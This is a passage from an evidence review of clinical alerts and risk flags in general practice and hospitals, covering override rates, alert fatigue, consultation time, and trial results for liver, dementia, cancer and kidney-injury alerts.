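Doctors sometimes dismiss an alert quickly because they already know its content, rather than through inattention. Each doctor received an average of about eight of these alerts for the same patient. Doctors' average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth, and familiarity must explain some of that fall. The danger is that doctors may dismiss an alert about a different patient just as quickly.

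### Why an override rate is not enough

Clinicians override an alert when they close it without doing what it recommends. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies of drug alerts, in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. A high override rate may therefore mean that clinicians are ignoring good advice or correctly ignoring bad advice.

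Suppose a practice receives 100 alerts for possible bowel cancer, and five of the patients have it. If the GPs override 90 alerts, the 10 they act on may include all five cancers or none. A GP might close an alert because the patient already has a colonoscopy booked at a private hospital, or because the clinic is running late. Unless the GP records a reason, both overrides look the same in the log.

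*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians in family and internal medicine overrode 52% of them, and emergency clinicians overrode 4%. Across specialties, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% when the patient had not. Family doctors probably see more people who already take the drug without trouble, which may explain their higher override rate. Overall acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024, so there was no sign that clinicians were tiring of the alert.

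Clinicians who accept an alert do not always act on it. In the drug-alert study *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, many physicians who accepted an alert later prescribed the same drug again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up alerts in US neurology clinics. In 121 visits, clinicians chose in the pop-up to assess the patient's suicide risk, but the notes for only 63 of those visits contained an assessment.

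*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an October 2026 review, recommends that managers track how many alerts each group of staff receives, how quickly they respond, why they override alerts and what happens to patients afterwards. Patient outcomes are needed to judge whether an override was right, but studies rarely report them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that drug alerts improved prescribing in 8 of 13 randomised trials, but 10 of the 13 did not report effects on patients.

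### Consultation length in 13 English practices

Even an alert that a GP rightly closes takes time. *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration*, published in 2025, measured consultation times in 13 practices in ERICA, the trial of the English cancer tools. The researchers collected at least two weeks of appointment data from each practice between September 2022 and August 2023, and timed each consultation from when the GP opened the patient's record to when they closed it.

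| Comparison | Difference before adjustment | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) | Difference the researchers had agreed was important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation with an alert, against one without | 5.85 minutes longer | 3.96 minutes longer (3.45 to 4.47) | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Half-day session with an alert, against one without | 11.85 minutes longer | 5.92 minutes longer (−1.52 to 13.35) | 10 minutes |
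| Consultations after an alert, against the same time a week later | 0.21 minutes longer | 0.12 minutes longer (−0.59 to 0.83) | None stated |

The researchers conclude that workload is no reason to avoid the tools, because sessions were not measurably longer. But the interval for the difference in session length includes both zero and more than ten minutes. The extra time in consultations with an alert may have lengthened sessions. The 617 sessions included 1,091 such consultations, or about 1.8 per session. At almost four extra minutes each, they would lengthen a session by about seven minutes, close to the researchers' estimate of 5.92. A study of this size could easily miss such a difference.

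The last row of the table shows no sign that GPs made up the time by hurrying later patients. Such hurrying is a reasonable concern, because an alert that draws attention to one patient may leave less for others. *Negative Spillover* (2023) raises a similar concern about a trial of sepsis alerts in intensive care, where extra attention to patients with alerts could have left less for the comparison group and made the alerts look better than they were.

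The alert may not have caused all of the extra 3.96 minutes. Patients whose records trigger a cancer alert are likely to be older and have more symptoms than other patients, and would probably need longer anyway. The researchers adjusted for the time of day, whether the consultation was by telephone, its place in the session and similar factors, which reduced the difference by almost two minutes, but they did not adjust for the patient's age or illness. A better comparison would be with patients whose records would have triggered an alert if their practices had the tools. The researchers could not identify these patients, and suggest installing an inactive version of the software to do so.

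The practices in the study logged about 6,080 alerts, far more than appeared in the 1,091 consultations. One consultation could contain several alerts, but a major reason for the gap was that GPs opened records for other tasks on days when they were not seeing patients. The study did not time those alerts, or the referral letters and follow-up calls that came later. The 3.96 minutes could therefore understate the time alerts add to a GP's week, even if it overstates the time an alert adds to a consultation.

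### What the GPs thought

Burns and colleagues' interviews with 18 GPs in the same trial help explain where the time goes. The GPs valued the alerts as protection for patients and themselves against a missed cancer. One called them "part of our working armoury". But many alerts were redundant, because the patient was already waiting for tests or the GP had a more likely explanation for the symptoms. Some thought the tools would be more useful in practices where patients seldom see the same doctor. The woman whose result went to a locum is an example.

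Alerts also complicated consultations. One GP described needing "three heads" to consider what the computer, the patient and the doctor each thought. GPs wondered whose priorities should come first and who was responsible if they disagreed with the software. Most thought the patient's reason for coming should come first, but a cancer alert can easily push it aside.

The GPs who kept the risk percentage from patients feared that patients would misunderstand it and become anxious. They were more comfortable talking about the symptoms behind it. Other GPs found that sharing the percentage helped them explain their reasoning. They also found that a 3% risk could persuade a patient to attend an appointment while reassuring them that cancer was unlikely.

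Some GPs expected to notice the alerts less and less. This was a prediction, not a measured effect, and it came from GPs who were using the tools and had agreed to be interviewed, so the sample probably left out those who had stopped paying attention. Fletcher, Burns and colleagues analysed the same interviews in *Cancer risk assessment tools on GP consultation workload* and found that existing pressures, the GP's experience and emotions, and the patient's characteristics all affected whether GPs attended to an alert.

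Australian GPs using Future Health Today told interviewers that its prompts were easy to use and fitted well into their work, according to *Adoption, acceptance, and use of a decision support tool*. The difference from the English tools may lie in what triggers the prompts. Future Health Today flags abnormal test results that have not been followed up, which a GP can check quickly. The English tools also use symptoms, which the GP may have entered while already considering cancer.

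GPs have long had mixed feelings about reminders. Gani, Litchfield and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, reviewed nine studies and found that GPs welcomed the reassurance that they had not missed anything important. They also complained of too many reminders and considered constant interruption a safety risk. Some doubted themselves after ignoring a reminder.

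### Perceived and measured time

Clinicians often think that decision-support tools lengthen consultations. Of 72 articles on general practice and primary care that reported clinicians' impressions, 36 found that clinicians thought the tools took extra time, and six that they thought the tools saved time. Measurements seldom confirmed the extra time. Five articles that compared consultations with and without a tool found no significant difference in length. Three others suggested that tools added time, and four suggested that they saved it.

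The GPs in the English trial may still be right. The alerts in that trial interrupt the consultation, and consultations with them were longer. None of the tools in the studies that found no effect interrupted the consultation, and in some of those studies clinicians hardly used the tool.

A GP who expects a tool to be slow may not use it, even if that impression is wrong. In one study of a diagnostic tool, consultations did not get longer across the whole group of GPs, but they did for 13 GPs who complained about the time, from an average of 13.53 minutes to 15.45. Another study found that physicians' sense of having too little time for alerts predicted burnout, but the hours they reported spending on alerts did not.

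### Which remedies work

*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a pilot in which a model helped decide when to show clinicians a reminder about shingles vaccination. The researchers compared three weeks with the model on to three weeks with it off. With the model on, weekly alerts fell from about 6,120 to 3,540, while vaccine orders hardly changed, from 331 to 326. Clinicians would therefore have ignored most of the alerts that the model removed. The pilot was too short to show whether they then paid more attention to other alerts.

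A hospital can also start with the alerts that clinicians override most. In a 2025 audit of one institution, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 11 of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Several had design faults, including one meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that another hospital removed about 13,000 alerts a month without a change in prescribing. These are before-and-after results at single hospitals, not trials.

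For cancer flags, software should target alerts by the patient's risk, not the GP's past behaviour. A model that learns to hide alerts from GPs who usually dismiss them could hide an alert about a woman's anaemia from the GP most likely to overlook it. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, found only single-site evidence that it is feasible to suppress alerts in this way, rank them by severity or require a reason for an override.

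Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that removing duplicate reminders could reduce alert fatigue, but their study was observational and did not test removal. Removing every repeat would also remove some that clinicians would have accepted. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians still accepted about 12% of later reminders of the same kind for the same patient. For a possible cancer, it would be safer to delay the repeat than to cancel it, and to show it sooner if a new result is worse.

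Postponing an alert helps only if it does not return too soon. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians who postponed an alert about smoking saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the alert came back. The researchers suggest a longer interval between appearances or a maximum of two or three per visit.

**A limit across the whole system.** That maximum would apply to one alert. A limit on all alerts would require somebody to decide whether a possible-cancer alert should displace a flu reminder or a prompt about a missing asthma code. None of the studies here tested such a limit in a trial. Hospital priorities are also an obstacle to a limit. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, hospital staff who oversee alerts reported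 that quality and safety leaders worried more about an alert that failed to appear than about one too many. Each new alert can seem justified on its own, and few hospitals retire old ones.

Changing an alert's wording alone seems to do little. In *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, a five-week randomised trial, a flu-vaccine alert that told nurses they could order the vaccine themselves appeared almost as often as the old version, which means that few of the alerts had been resolved. In a simulation, *Design Principles Developed through User-Centered and Socio-Technical Methods Improve Clinician Satisfaction* (2020), redesigned drug alerts did not raise acceptance either, although with the new design clinicians' orders matched what they had clicked.

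Timing may matter more. Many alerts, including the English cancer alerts, appear when a clinician opens a record. A junior doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (February 2026) explained why such alerts fail: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". By contrast, *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (January 2026) tested an alert for outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. The share of patients getting the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and clinicians took a median of seven seconds to deal with the alert. The study had no control group, but supportive care, which the alert was not meant to change, stayed about the same. There is no equally obvious moment to show a cancer alert, because the patient may have come about an unrelated problem.

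Randomised trials have tested passive messages as a remedy for alert fatigue. Walsh and colleagues compared a pop-up with a passive notice in 596 visits by patients whose estimated risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was at least 2%. Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the notice. They documented an assessment in 22% and 4% of visits respectively, compared with 8% a year earlier, when neither message was in use. In Atlas and colleagues' trial, passive reminders about overdue cancer follow-up had no measurable effect.

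In Walsh and colleagues' six-month trial, the pop-up appeared in fewer than 4% of all visits to the clinics. It might not be as successful in a practice where several pop-ups appear at every visit. The trial also did not show that the assessments helped patients, because neither group had any recorded suicide attempts or episodes of suicidal thoughts in the following 30 days.

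## What trials show about referrals, tests and diagnoses

Trials of referral flags need to count referrals, tests and diagnoses separately, because a clinician who responds to an alert may order a scan that the patient never attends or that finds nothing. Few of these trials also measure patients' health. Some trials randomise individual patients to have their flag shown or hidden. Others randomise whole practices or care teams, known as clusters, so that doctors do not apply what they learn from the alerts to patients in the comparison group. A cluster trial needs more patients, because people at the same practice tend to get similar care.

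### FIB-4 reminders for people with diabetes

People with type 2 diabetes often have fatty liver disease, and their doctors already order most of the blood tests that FIB-4 needs. *Clinical care pathway to detect advanced liver disease* (2023) describes a trial that randomised 1,061 patients at five general medical or diabetes clinics in Hong Kong and Malaysia between May 2020 and October 2021. For 533 patients, the clinics calculated FIB-4 and a second score based on AST and platelets, and sent the doctor an electronic reminder if the result was abnormal. The doctors of the other 528 could see the raw blood results but got no score or reminder.

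Of the 165 patients in the reminder group with a raised score, 55 (33.3%) had a referral to a liver specialist or a specific test for scarring within a year, compared with 4 of 131 (3.1%) in the comparison group. Doctors confirmed advanced liver disease in 11 of the 533 patients in the reminder group and 1 of the 528 in the comparison group. That is roughly one extra diagnosis for every 16 reminders.

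Because the researchers assigned patients at random, the comparison group probably had about as many people with advanced disease as the reminder group, but their doctors hardly looked for it. More patients in the reminder group had raised scores (31% against 25%), but that gap is far too small to explain eleven diagnoses against one.

Two-thirds of the patients with a reminder, 110 people, still had no referral or test. If all 11 diagnoses came from the 55 who did, one in five of those 55 had advanced disease, and the same rate among the other 110 would mean 22 more cases. The real number is probably lower, because doctors tend to refer the patients who worry them most. ACP's *EHR-based clinical pathway may improve care for advanced liver disease* (2023) reports that confirmed advanced disease was uncommon even with the reminders.

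The trial's design limits what a health service can infer from it. According to its registry entry, copied on the website MedPath, the patients were aged 18 to 70 and had agreed in writing to take part. Staff typed in the reminders by hand to imitate an automatic system, and each message stayed active for a year. The results are therefore good evidence of how doctors respond to a persistent reminder, but not of whether real software would have kept running and picked the right patients. The size of the gain is also uncertain because there were only 12 diagnoses in total, and the plausible range is 0.6 to 3.5 extra diagnoses per 100 patients with diabetes.

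### Similar alerts with little response

Doctors at Wake Forest University in North Carolina tried an alert based on the same formula and got a much weaker response. *A Clinical Decision Support Tool Increases Rates of Confirmatory Testing in MASLD*, by Xiao, Miller and colleagues, describes three primary-care clinics that used the alert for three months. (MASLD is the current name for fatty liver disease linked to obesity and diabetes.) The alert appeared when a patient had a FIB-4 above 1.3 and either diabetes or at least two other metabolic risk factors. It prompted the clinician to order a liver stiffness scan, refer the patient, or both.

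The alert appeared in 1,410 visits, and clinicians ignored it in 75.4% of them. Orders for confirmatory tests rose from none to 2.1%, or about 30 orders if the percentage refers to all those visits. Referrals rose from 4% to 20%, but the researchers calculated a 12% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. A rise of 16 percentage points across 1,410 visits could not plausibly be due to chance, so the referral percentages must describe a much smaller group of patients. The abstract does not mention random allocation. It also counts visits, so the same patient may be counted more than once.

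Several things could explain why the results differed from those in Hong Kong and Malaysia. The Asian trial gave doctors a year to act, while Xiao and colleagues measured what happened around each visit. The Wake Forest alert seems to have used a cut-off of 1.3 for everyone, without the higher cut-off for people over 65. In the Japanese health checks, most people aged 70 or over with fatty liver scored 1.3 or higher. If most of a clinician's older patients with diabetes trigger the same alert, ignoring it is understandable. Xiao and colleagues suggest refining the trigger and the screen design.

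Another project increased automatic FIB-4 scoring with little change in care. According to a summary by JoVE, a scientific publisher, the share of visits with an automatic score rose from 22.4% to 54.2%. Among patients with raised scores, scans rose from none to three and referrals stayed at two. Clinicians mentioned shared responsibility for the problem, low trust in the tools and a poor fit with their daily work.

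Without any alert, follow-up of raised scores is rare. *Identifying and Linking Patients At Risk for MASLD with Advanced Fibrosis* covers 3,133 primary-care patients whose FIB-4 score suggested a high risk. Only 1.7% had a scan and 8.2% were referred to a specialist. Patients with inconclusive scores were referred just as often, so the score seems to have had little influence on clinicians. Of the 114 patients with a high or inconclusive score who did have a scan, 47 had advanced scarring. That share would fall if clinicians scanned everyone with a raised score, since they probably chose these patients for other reasons too. Still, a liver flag could improve a lot on usual care, though the Wake Forest clinics achieved little of that improvement.

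### DULCE: a liver flag from heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signals, and many adults have one for reasons unrelated to the liver. Liver scarring can raise pressure in nearby blood vessels and affect the heart. Researchers at Mayo Clinic, a US health system, trained a machine-learning model to detect the resulting changes in the ECG. DULCE, their trial of the model, is the largest completed trial of a liver flag in this section. *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis* (Boateng and Duong, 2026) summarises its design and results.

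The researchers randomised 98 care teams in 45 primary-care practices in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The model ran once a week on the ECGs of 15,596 adults with no earlier diagnosis of advanced liver disease. In half of the teams, clinicians got an automatic message recommending an evaluation and a sequence of non-invasive liver tests when the model's output passed a threshold of 0.51. In the other teams, the model scored the ECGs but clinicians did not see the results. The model flagged about 17% of patients in each group.

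| New diagnosis within 180 days | Clinicians saw the flags | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced liver disease, all patients | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Advanced liver disease, flagged patients | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Any liver scarring, all patients | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Any liver scarring, flagged patients | 8.4% | 1.1% |

The teams that received messages had about 1,400 flagged patients. They diagnosed advanced disease in about 46 more of these patients than they would have at the usual-care rate, or about one extra diagnosis for every 30 flagged patients.

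The number of tests done for each extra diagnosis is harder to establish. Boateng and Duong report that clinicians did not always follow the messages, but give no percentage. The registry entry, as copied in trials.co's *A Study to Detect Advanced Liver Disease Via AI-enabled Electrocardiogram* (2023), lists the number of patients who did not complete the recommended tests as a planned outcome. If half of the flagged patients had the tests, there was one extra diagnosis for every 15 patients tested, compared with one for every six if only a fifth had them. In the second case, many cases would remain undiscovered among the untested patients. A service planning to copy DULCE needs the number of tests per extra diagnosis to work out how many scans to buy.

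In the usual-care teams, the percentages for any scarring and for advanced disease were the same, so doctors working without the flag found almost no disease at an earlier stage. With the messages, nearly half of the diagnoses in flagged patients were of milder scarring. This could be an advantage, because a less damaged liver is more likely to recover. But milder scarring may never progress, and the trial ended too soon to tell.

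The usual-care teams' results also test the model itself, because their clinicians did not know whom it had flagged. They diagnosed advanced disease in 1.1% of flagged patients and about 0.4% of the others. The flag was informative, but the unflagged group was almost five times as large and contained more than half of the diagnoses, so the absence of a message should not reassure clinicians about the liver.

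DULCE has other limits. About 96% of the patients were White, and all attended the health system that developed the model. The diagnoses came from scans and blood tests, which can misclassify patients close to a cut-off. Mayo Clinic's news release gives the number of patients as 11,513 instead of 15,596, with no explanation for the difference.

An earlier trial used an ECG model to look for a weakly pumping heart, which doctors can confirm with an echocardiogram (a heart ultrasound). *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that researchers randomised 120 primary-care teams with 22,641 patients. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients when they had the model and 1.6% when they didn't. The number of echocardiograms did not differ significantly between the groups. If the numbers really were about equal, the model helped doctors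 choose better whom to scan without adding scans, which would be especially useful to a service with a waiting list. No comparable result is known for DULCE, where few of the flagged patients would otherwise have had a liver scan.

### The Indiana dementia trial

In *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025) tested a flag for dementia, which no single test can confirm. Their trial included 5,325 people aged 65 or over at nine Indianapolis clinics run by Eskenazi Health, which serves mostly low-income patients. None had a recorded diagnosis of dementia or of mild cognitive impairment, a milder decline in memory or thinking.

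The researchers assigned three clinics to each of three approaches. In the first group, clinicians worked as usual. In the second, a machine-learning algorithm read at least three years of each patient's record, and the clinician got an inbox message if the risk score was above 59%. The third group used the same algorithm plus a ten-question multiple-choice questionnaire that patients could complete through the online portal in less than three minutes. The messages named the features behind a positive result and recommended referral to a specialist memory clinic.

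| Within 12 months | Usual care | Algorithm | Algorithm and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| New diagnosis | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Adjusted odds ratio for diagnosis (95% confidence interval) | 1 | 0.84 (0.63 to 1.11) | 1.31 (1.05 to 1.64) |
| Had a diagnostic assessment | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |

The algorithm alone did not raise the number of diagnoses, even though in all three groups the patients it scored as high risk were more likely to get a diagnosis. Clinicians probably already knew about many of these patients, or did not trust or act on the message.

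The better result in the third group is difficult to credit to the questionnaire. Only 476 of the 2,301 patients (20.7%) completed it, partly because only about 40% of Eskenazi's older patients had an active portal account. Boustani and colleagues do not compare patients by whether they completed it, but by their figures, 290 of the 1,825 who did not (15.9%) got a diagnosis, compared with 65 of the 476 who did (13.7%). Most of the extra diagnoses therefore came from patients who had not completed the questionnaire.

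Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have made clinicians trust the algorithm more, but they did not measure trust. The clinics in the third group may also have been better at diagnosing dementia from the start, or may have had more patients who were developing it. With only three clinics in each group, chance could easily produce such a difference. The clinics ranged from 27 to 1,131 eligible patients, and one clinic supplied almost half of the third group.

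The number of clinics affects the arithmetic as well. Patients at one clinic share doctors and habits, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. The loss is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of patients per clinic, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinics. Boustani and colleagues estimated ρ at below 0.01. Because the average clinic had 592 patients, even a ρ of 0.002 gives a design effect of about 2.2. By a rough calculation, the interval around the odds ratio of 1.31 would then run from about 0.9 to 1.8, and the result would no longer be statistically significant. With only nine clinics, the estimate of ρ is crude, so a value of 0.002 is hard to rule out. The researchers did correct their analysis for the small number of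 clinics, and a separate comparison of clinic averages gave a result in the same direction.

The conclusion that the combined approach works is therefore plausible but weakly supported. The trial also had no group with the questionnaire alone, so a service cannot use it to judge whether the algorithm is worth buying. An earlier Indiana trial of memory tests given by research assistants found almost no difference in diagnoses (3.4% against 3.1%), but a Bronx trial in patients who already had concerns about their memory found a large improvement in dementia care. Flags may work better for people who have noticed a problem, perhaps because both patient and doctor then have a reason to follow up.

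### Abnormal blood results in Australia

The most thorough trial of a rule-based flag in general practice tested Future Health Today, the Australian tool that flags possible undiagnosed cancer. The researchers randomised practices in Victoria and Tasmania, and 40 completed the trial. GPs in 21 of these practices had the tool's cancer module, while those in the other 19 had its kidney disease module, to account for any improvement that comes simply from joining a quality project.

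After 12 months, 76.0% of the 3,709 flagged patients in the cancer-module practices had received the recommended follow-up, compared with 70.0% of 3,846 in the other practices. The main analysis, which accounted for similarities among patients at the same practice, practice size and the wealth of the area, put the difference at 2.6 percentage points. The confidence interval was −2.8 to 7.9, so the module may have had no effect or a modest benefit. A planned analysis that adjusted for more characteristics put the difference at 5.3 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 10.4. The trial found no clear effect on cancer diagnoses, the time to a first investigation or costs.

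The researchers had expected about 30% of patients in the comparison practices to get appropriate follow-up, and had designed the trial to detect a 20-point improvement. Because 70% were already followed up, an improvement of that size would have left only 10% without follow-up. Such an improvement was unlikely during the pandemic, with GPs free to use the tool as they liked.

The high figure may not be typical. Only 50 of the 775 practices assessed joined the trial, and keen practices probably follow up results better than average. The definition of follow-up was also generous because it included recording a relevant symptom, although leaving symptoms out hardly changed the difference between the groups. The practices made little use of the training sessions, which drew three to nine participants each.

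Messages to clinicians did lead to more evaluations in Murphy and colleagues' US trial, but the researchers contacted clinicians only about patients whom usual care had already missed. This gave the trial an advantage over the Australian module, which drew its patients from everyone with a relevant abnormal result. If the 62-year-old woman with anaemia attended one of the Australian practices, a GP would probably follow up her result without a prompt. The module could help only if she were among the 30% who would otherwise be overlooked.

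### ERICA and the stage of cancer at diagnosis

The English trial ERICA goes further than any of these trials by testing whether alerts lead to earlier diagnosis. Hamilton and colleagues planned to randomise 530 practices and give half of them the tools with 2% alerts. The tools cover cancers of the bowel, lung, bladder, kidney and ovary, and cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, counted as one. The main outcome is the share of these cancers that doctors diagnose at stage 1 or 2, when a cure is more likely, rather than at stage 3 or 4. The researchers take this data from the national cancer registry, so practices do not have to collect it.

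The intervention ran from April 2022 to March 2024. About 35% of these cancers were at an early stage in 2018, and the trial can reliably detect a fall of 4.8 percentage points in the share diagnosed late. Hamilton and colleagues concede that this is a large effect, and that a much smaller one would still be valuable but would need an impossibly large trial to detect. A negative result would therefore rule out a large improvement but not a small one. *ERICA Study Powerpoint*, from Skyline, the system that delivers the tools, lists 477 participating practices. The sample size calculation required 478, and the original target included extra practices to cover losses.

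The share of cancers found early can also rise without any fall in the number of late cancers. Suppose a group of practices normally diagnoses 35 early and 65 late cancers. If the alerts lead doctors to find 10 more early cancers, some of them perhaps overdiagnosed, without preventing any late ones, the early share rises from 35% to 41% (45 of 110). That is a bigger change than the trial is designed to detect. To check for this, the researchers also plan to count all the cancers that each practice diagnoses. They will also measure survival, urgent referrals, investigations such as colonoscopies, and the stage of six cancers that the tools do not cover.

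ERICA has yet to report its main result. The trial's registry record, ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), lists the study as completed, with an intended publication date of December 2025. Cancer Research UK, the funder, says on its page *A trial assessing at the usefulness of electronic tools* that it will provide results when they are available. The October 2026 post by Abel, one of the investigators, gives no results. The published findings on consultation times and GPs' opinions of the tools are not a substitute for the main result.

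### Possible harm: kidney alerts in hospitals

Trials in primary care have been too small or too short to detect most harms. The clearest warning comes from hospital alerts about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that software can recognise from rising blood creatinine. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 adults at six Yale-affiliated hospitals to have an alert or not.

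Alerts for acute kidney injury led to slightly more urine tests and creatinine measurements, and doctors recorded the condition more often. According to the NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, a brief summary of the trial, the main result was that 21.3% of patients with an alert died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without one. However, Physician's Weekly reports that at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without.

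If the alerts caused that gap, they killed about one patient in 14 at those two hospitals. An effect that large is hard to reconcile with the small changes in care that the researchers observed. The result also comes from only two of the six hospitals, and when researchers compare many subgroups, some will differ by chance. However, a doctor without a kidney specialist nearby might respond to an alert by giving too much fluid or stopping a drug the patient needs. Although the finding does not prove harm, it is a good reason not to assume that more information is harmless, and to measure deaths in trials of alerts.

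Later evidence is mixed. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts had no clear effect on deaths (risk ratio 0.96, interval 0.89 to 1.03), but they increased consultations with kidney specialists by 45% and dialysis by 16%. The extra dialysis could be timely treatment or overtreatment, and Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of that evidence as very low.

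Kidney injury was less likely to worsen when the alert came with advice on what to do (risk ratio 0.85, against 0.91 for all alerts). But some of these studies were not randomised, and the randomised trials alone were inconclusive. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) randomised 2,208 patients to usual care or to an alert with recommended actions. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injury in the alert group, but the patients did no better.

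A narrower alert had a more encouraging result. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts for patients who had kidney injury and were taking a drug that could make it worse. Doctors stopped the drugs more often, and one subgroup had better outcomes, according to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022). The subgroup benefit deserves the same caution as the subgroup deaths in the earlier trial. But a doctor can stop a named drug at once, whereas after a general warning about the kidneys, the doctor must first work out what to do.

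### Why the results differ

| Trial | Measure | Usual care | With the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong and Malaysia | Referral or liver test after a raised score | 3.1% | 33.3% |
| Wake Forest | Confirmatory test ordered | 0% | 2.1% |
| DULCE | Advanced liver disease found in flagged patients | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| Indiana, algorithm alone | New diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment | 12.4% | 10.3% |
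| Indiana, algorithm and questionnaire | The same | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Australia | Recommended follow-up of abnormal results | 70.0% | 76.0% (2.6 points after adjustment) |

The liver trials with the clearest gains started from very low rates of testing or diagnosis. In the Australian trial, usual care was already good. In the Indiana trial, the researchers expected about 6% of patients in the usual-care clinics to get a diagnosis, but 12.4% did. Both teams relied on earlier studies and greatly underestimated usual care. Before buying a tool, a health service can avoid this mistake by counting how many of its own patients with abnormal results have no follow-up.

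A simple formula separates the effect of the model from the effect of the clinicians:

extra diagnoses per 100 flags = D × (T₁ − T₀)

D is the number of patients with the disease per 100 flagged. T₁ and T₀ are the shares of flagged patients who get the confirmatory test with and without an alert. The formula assumes that the test is accurate and that clinicians do not pick out the sickest patients for testing.

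Suppose that 20 of every 100 extra tests lead to a diagnosis. If alerts raise testing from 3.1% to 33.3% of flagged patients, as in Hong Kong and Malaysia, they add about six diagnoses per 100 flags. If testing rises from 0% to 2.1%, as at Wake Forest, they add 0.4. A better model that raised the yield to 30 diagnoses per 100 tests would increase the Wake Forest figure to only 0.6, while persuading clinicians to test 10% of the patients flagged by the old model would increase it to 2. When so few flagged patients are tested, persuading clinicians to test more of them is likely to add diagnoses sooner than improving the model.

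The two are connected, however, because clinicians who keep finding healthy patients may stop testing, so a more accurate model could raise T₁ as well as D. The formula is also not useful when clinicians already test everyone they should, because T₁ − T₀ is then close to zero however accurate the model is.

The trials with a good response also gave clinicians a clear next step. DULCE's message set out a sequence of tests, and the Asian reminder led to a liver specialist or a scan. *From Evidence to Implementation*, a review of FIB-4 in Saudi primary care, likewise recommends that each raised score lead into a defined pathway instead of an isolated alert. But a clear next step was not enough at Wake Forest, where the alert offered a scan and a referral, or in Indiana, where the message recommended a memory clinic. Clinicians there may have lacked the time or conviction to act on the messages.

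Comparisons between trials are weak evidence for any of these explanations, because the diseases, countries and measures differ. Trials that keep the flag the same and change the support around it provide better evidence. Atlas and colleagues did this, and found that adding letters and phone calls to passive reminders improved follow-up. None of the trials here compared a more accurate model with a less accurate one while keeping the message and support the same.

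### More diagnoses and better health

Nearly all the primary-care results so far concern what clinicians did or found. An earlier diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to a treatment that works better at that stage. For dementia, Boustani and colleagues mention lifestyle changes, drugs for early Alzheimer's disease and a new US support programme for patients and families. They also note that the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for cognitive impairment in primary care. Their count of diagnoses includes mild cognitive impairment, and nobody checked whether the recorded diagnoses were correct.

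In Mayo Clinic's release on DULCE, a co-author suggests that the technology "may have saved lives". The trial measured diagnoses within 180 days, so it can't show whether that is true. Mayo's researchers plan to follow the newly diagnosed patients for two years, but survival after diagnosis can mislead. Suppose a man's liver will fail in 2031 and he will die in 2032 whatever his doctors do. If they find the disease only when his liver fails, he lives one year after diagnosis. If a flag helps them find it in 2026, he lives six years after diagnosis but dies on the same day. To avoid this effect, called lead-time bias, researchers have to compare survival among all patients of the two groups of care teams, including those who were never diagnosed.

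A trial needs far more patients to detect a difference in complications or deaths than a difference in diagnoses. DULCE's messages produced about 40 extra diagnoses of advanced disease among 8,034 patients. If early treatment spared one in ten of those 40 a serious complication, the group would have four fewer complications. If 2% of patients would normally have one during follow-up, the total would fall from 161 to 157, and chance alone would often produce a bigger gap. This is why researchers settle for diagnoses, and why ERICA's investigators chose the stage of cancer as a compromise. Registries make longer follow-up cheaper, since a trial that has randomised whole practices can go on counting deaths without contacting anyone. The ERICA team plans to report survival at one year and, in a later paper, at five.

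## How flags at scale can overload diagnostic services

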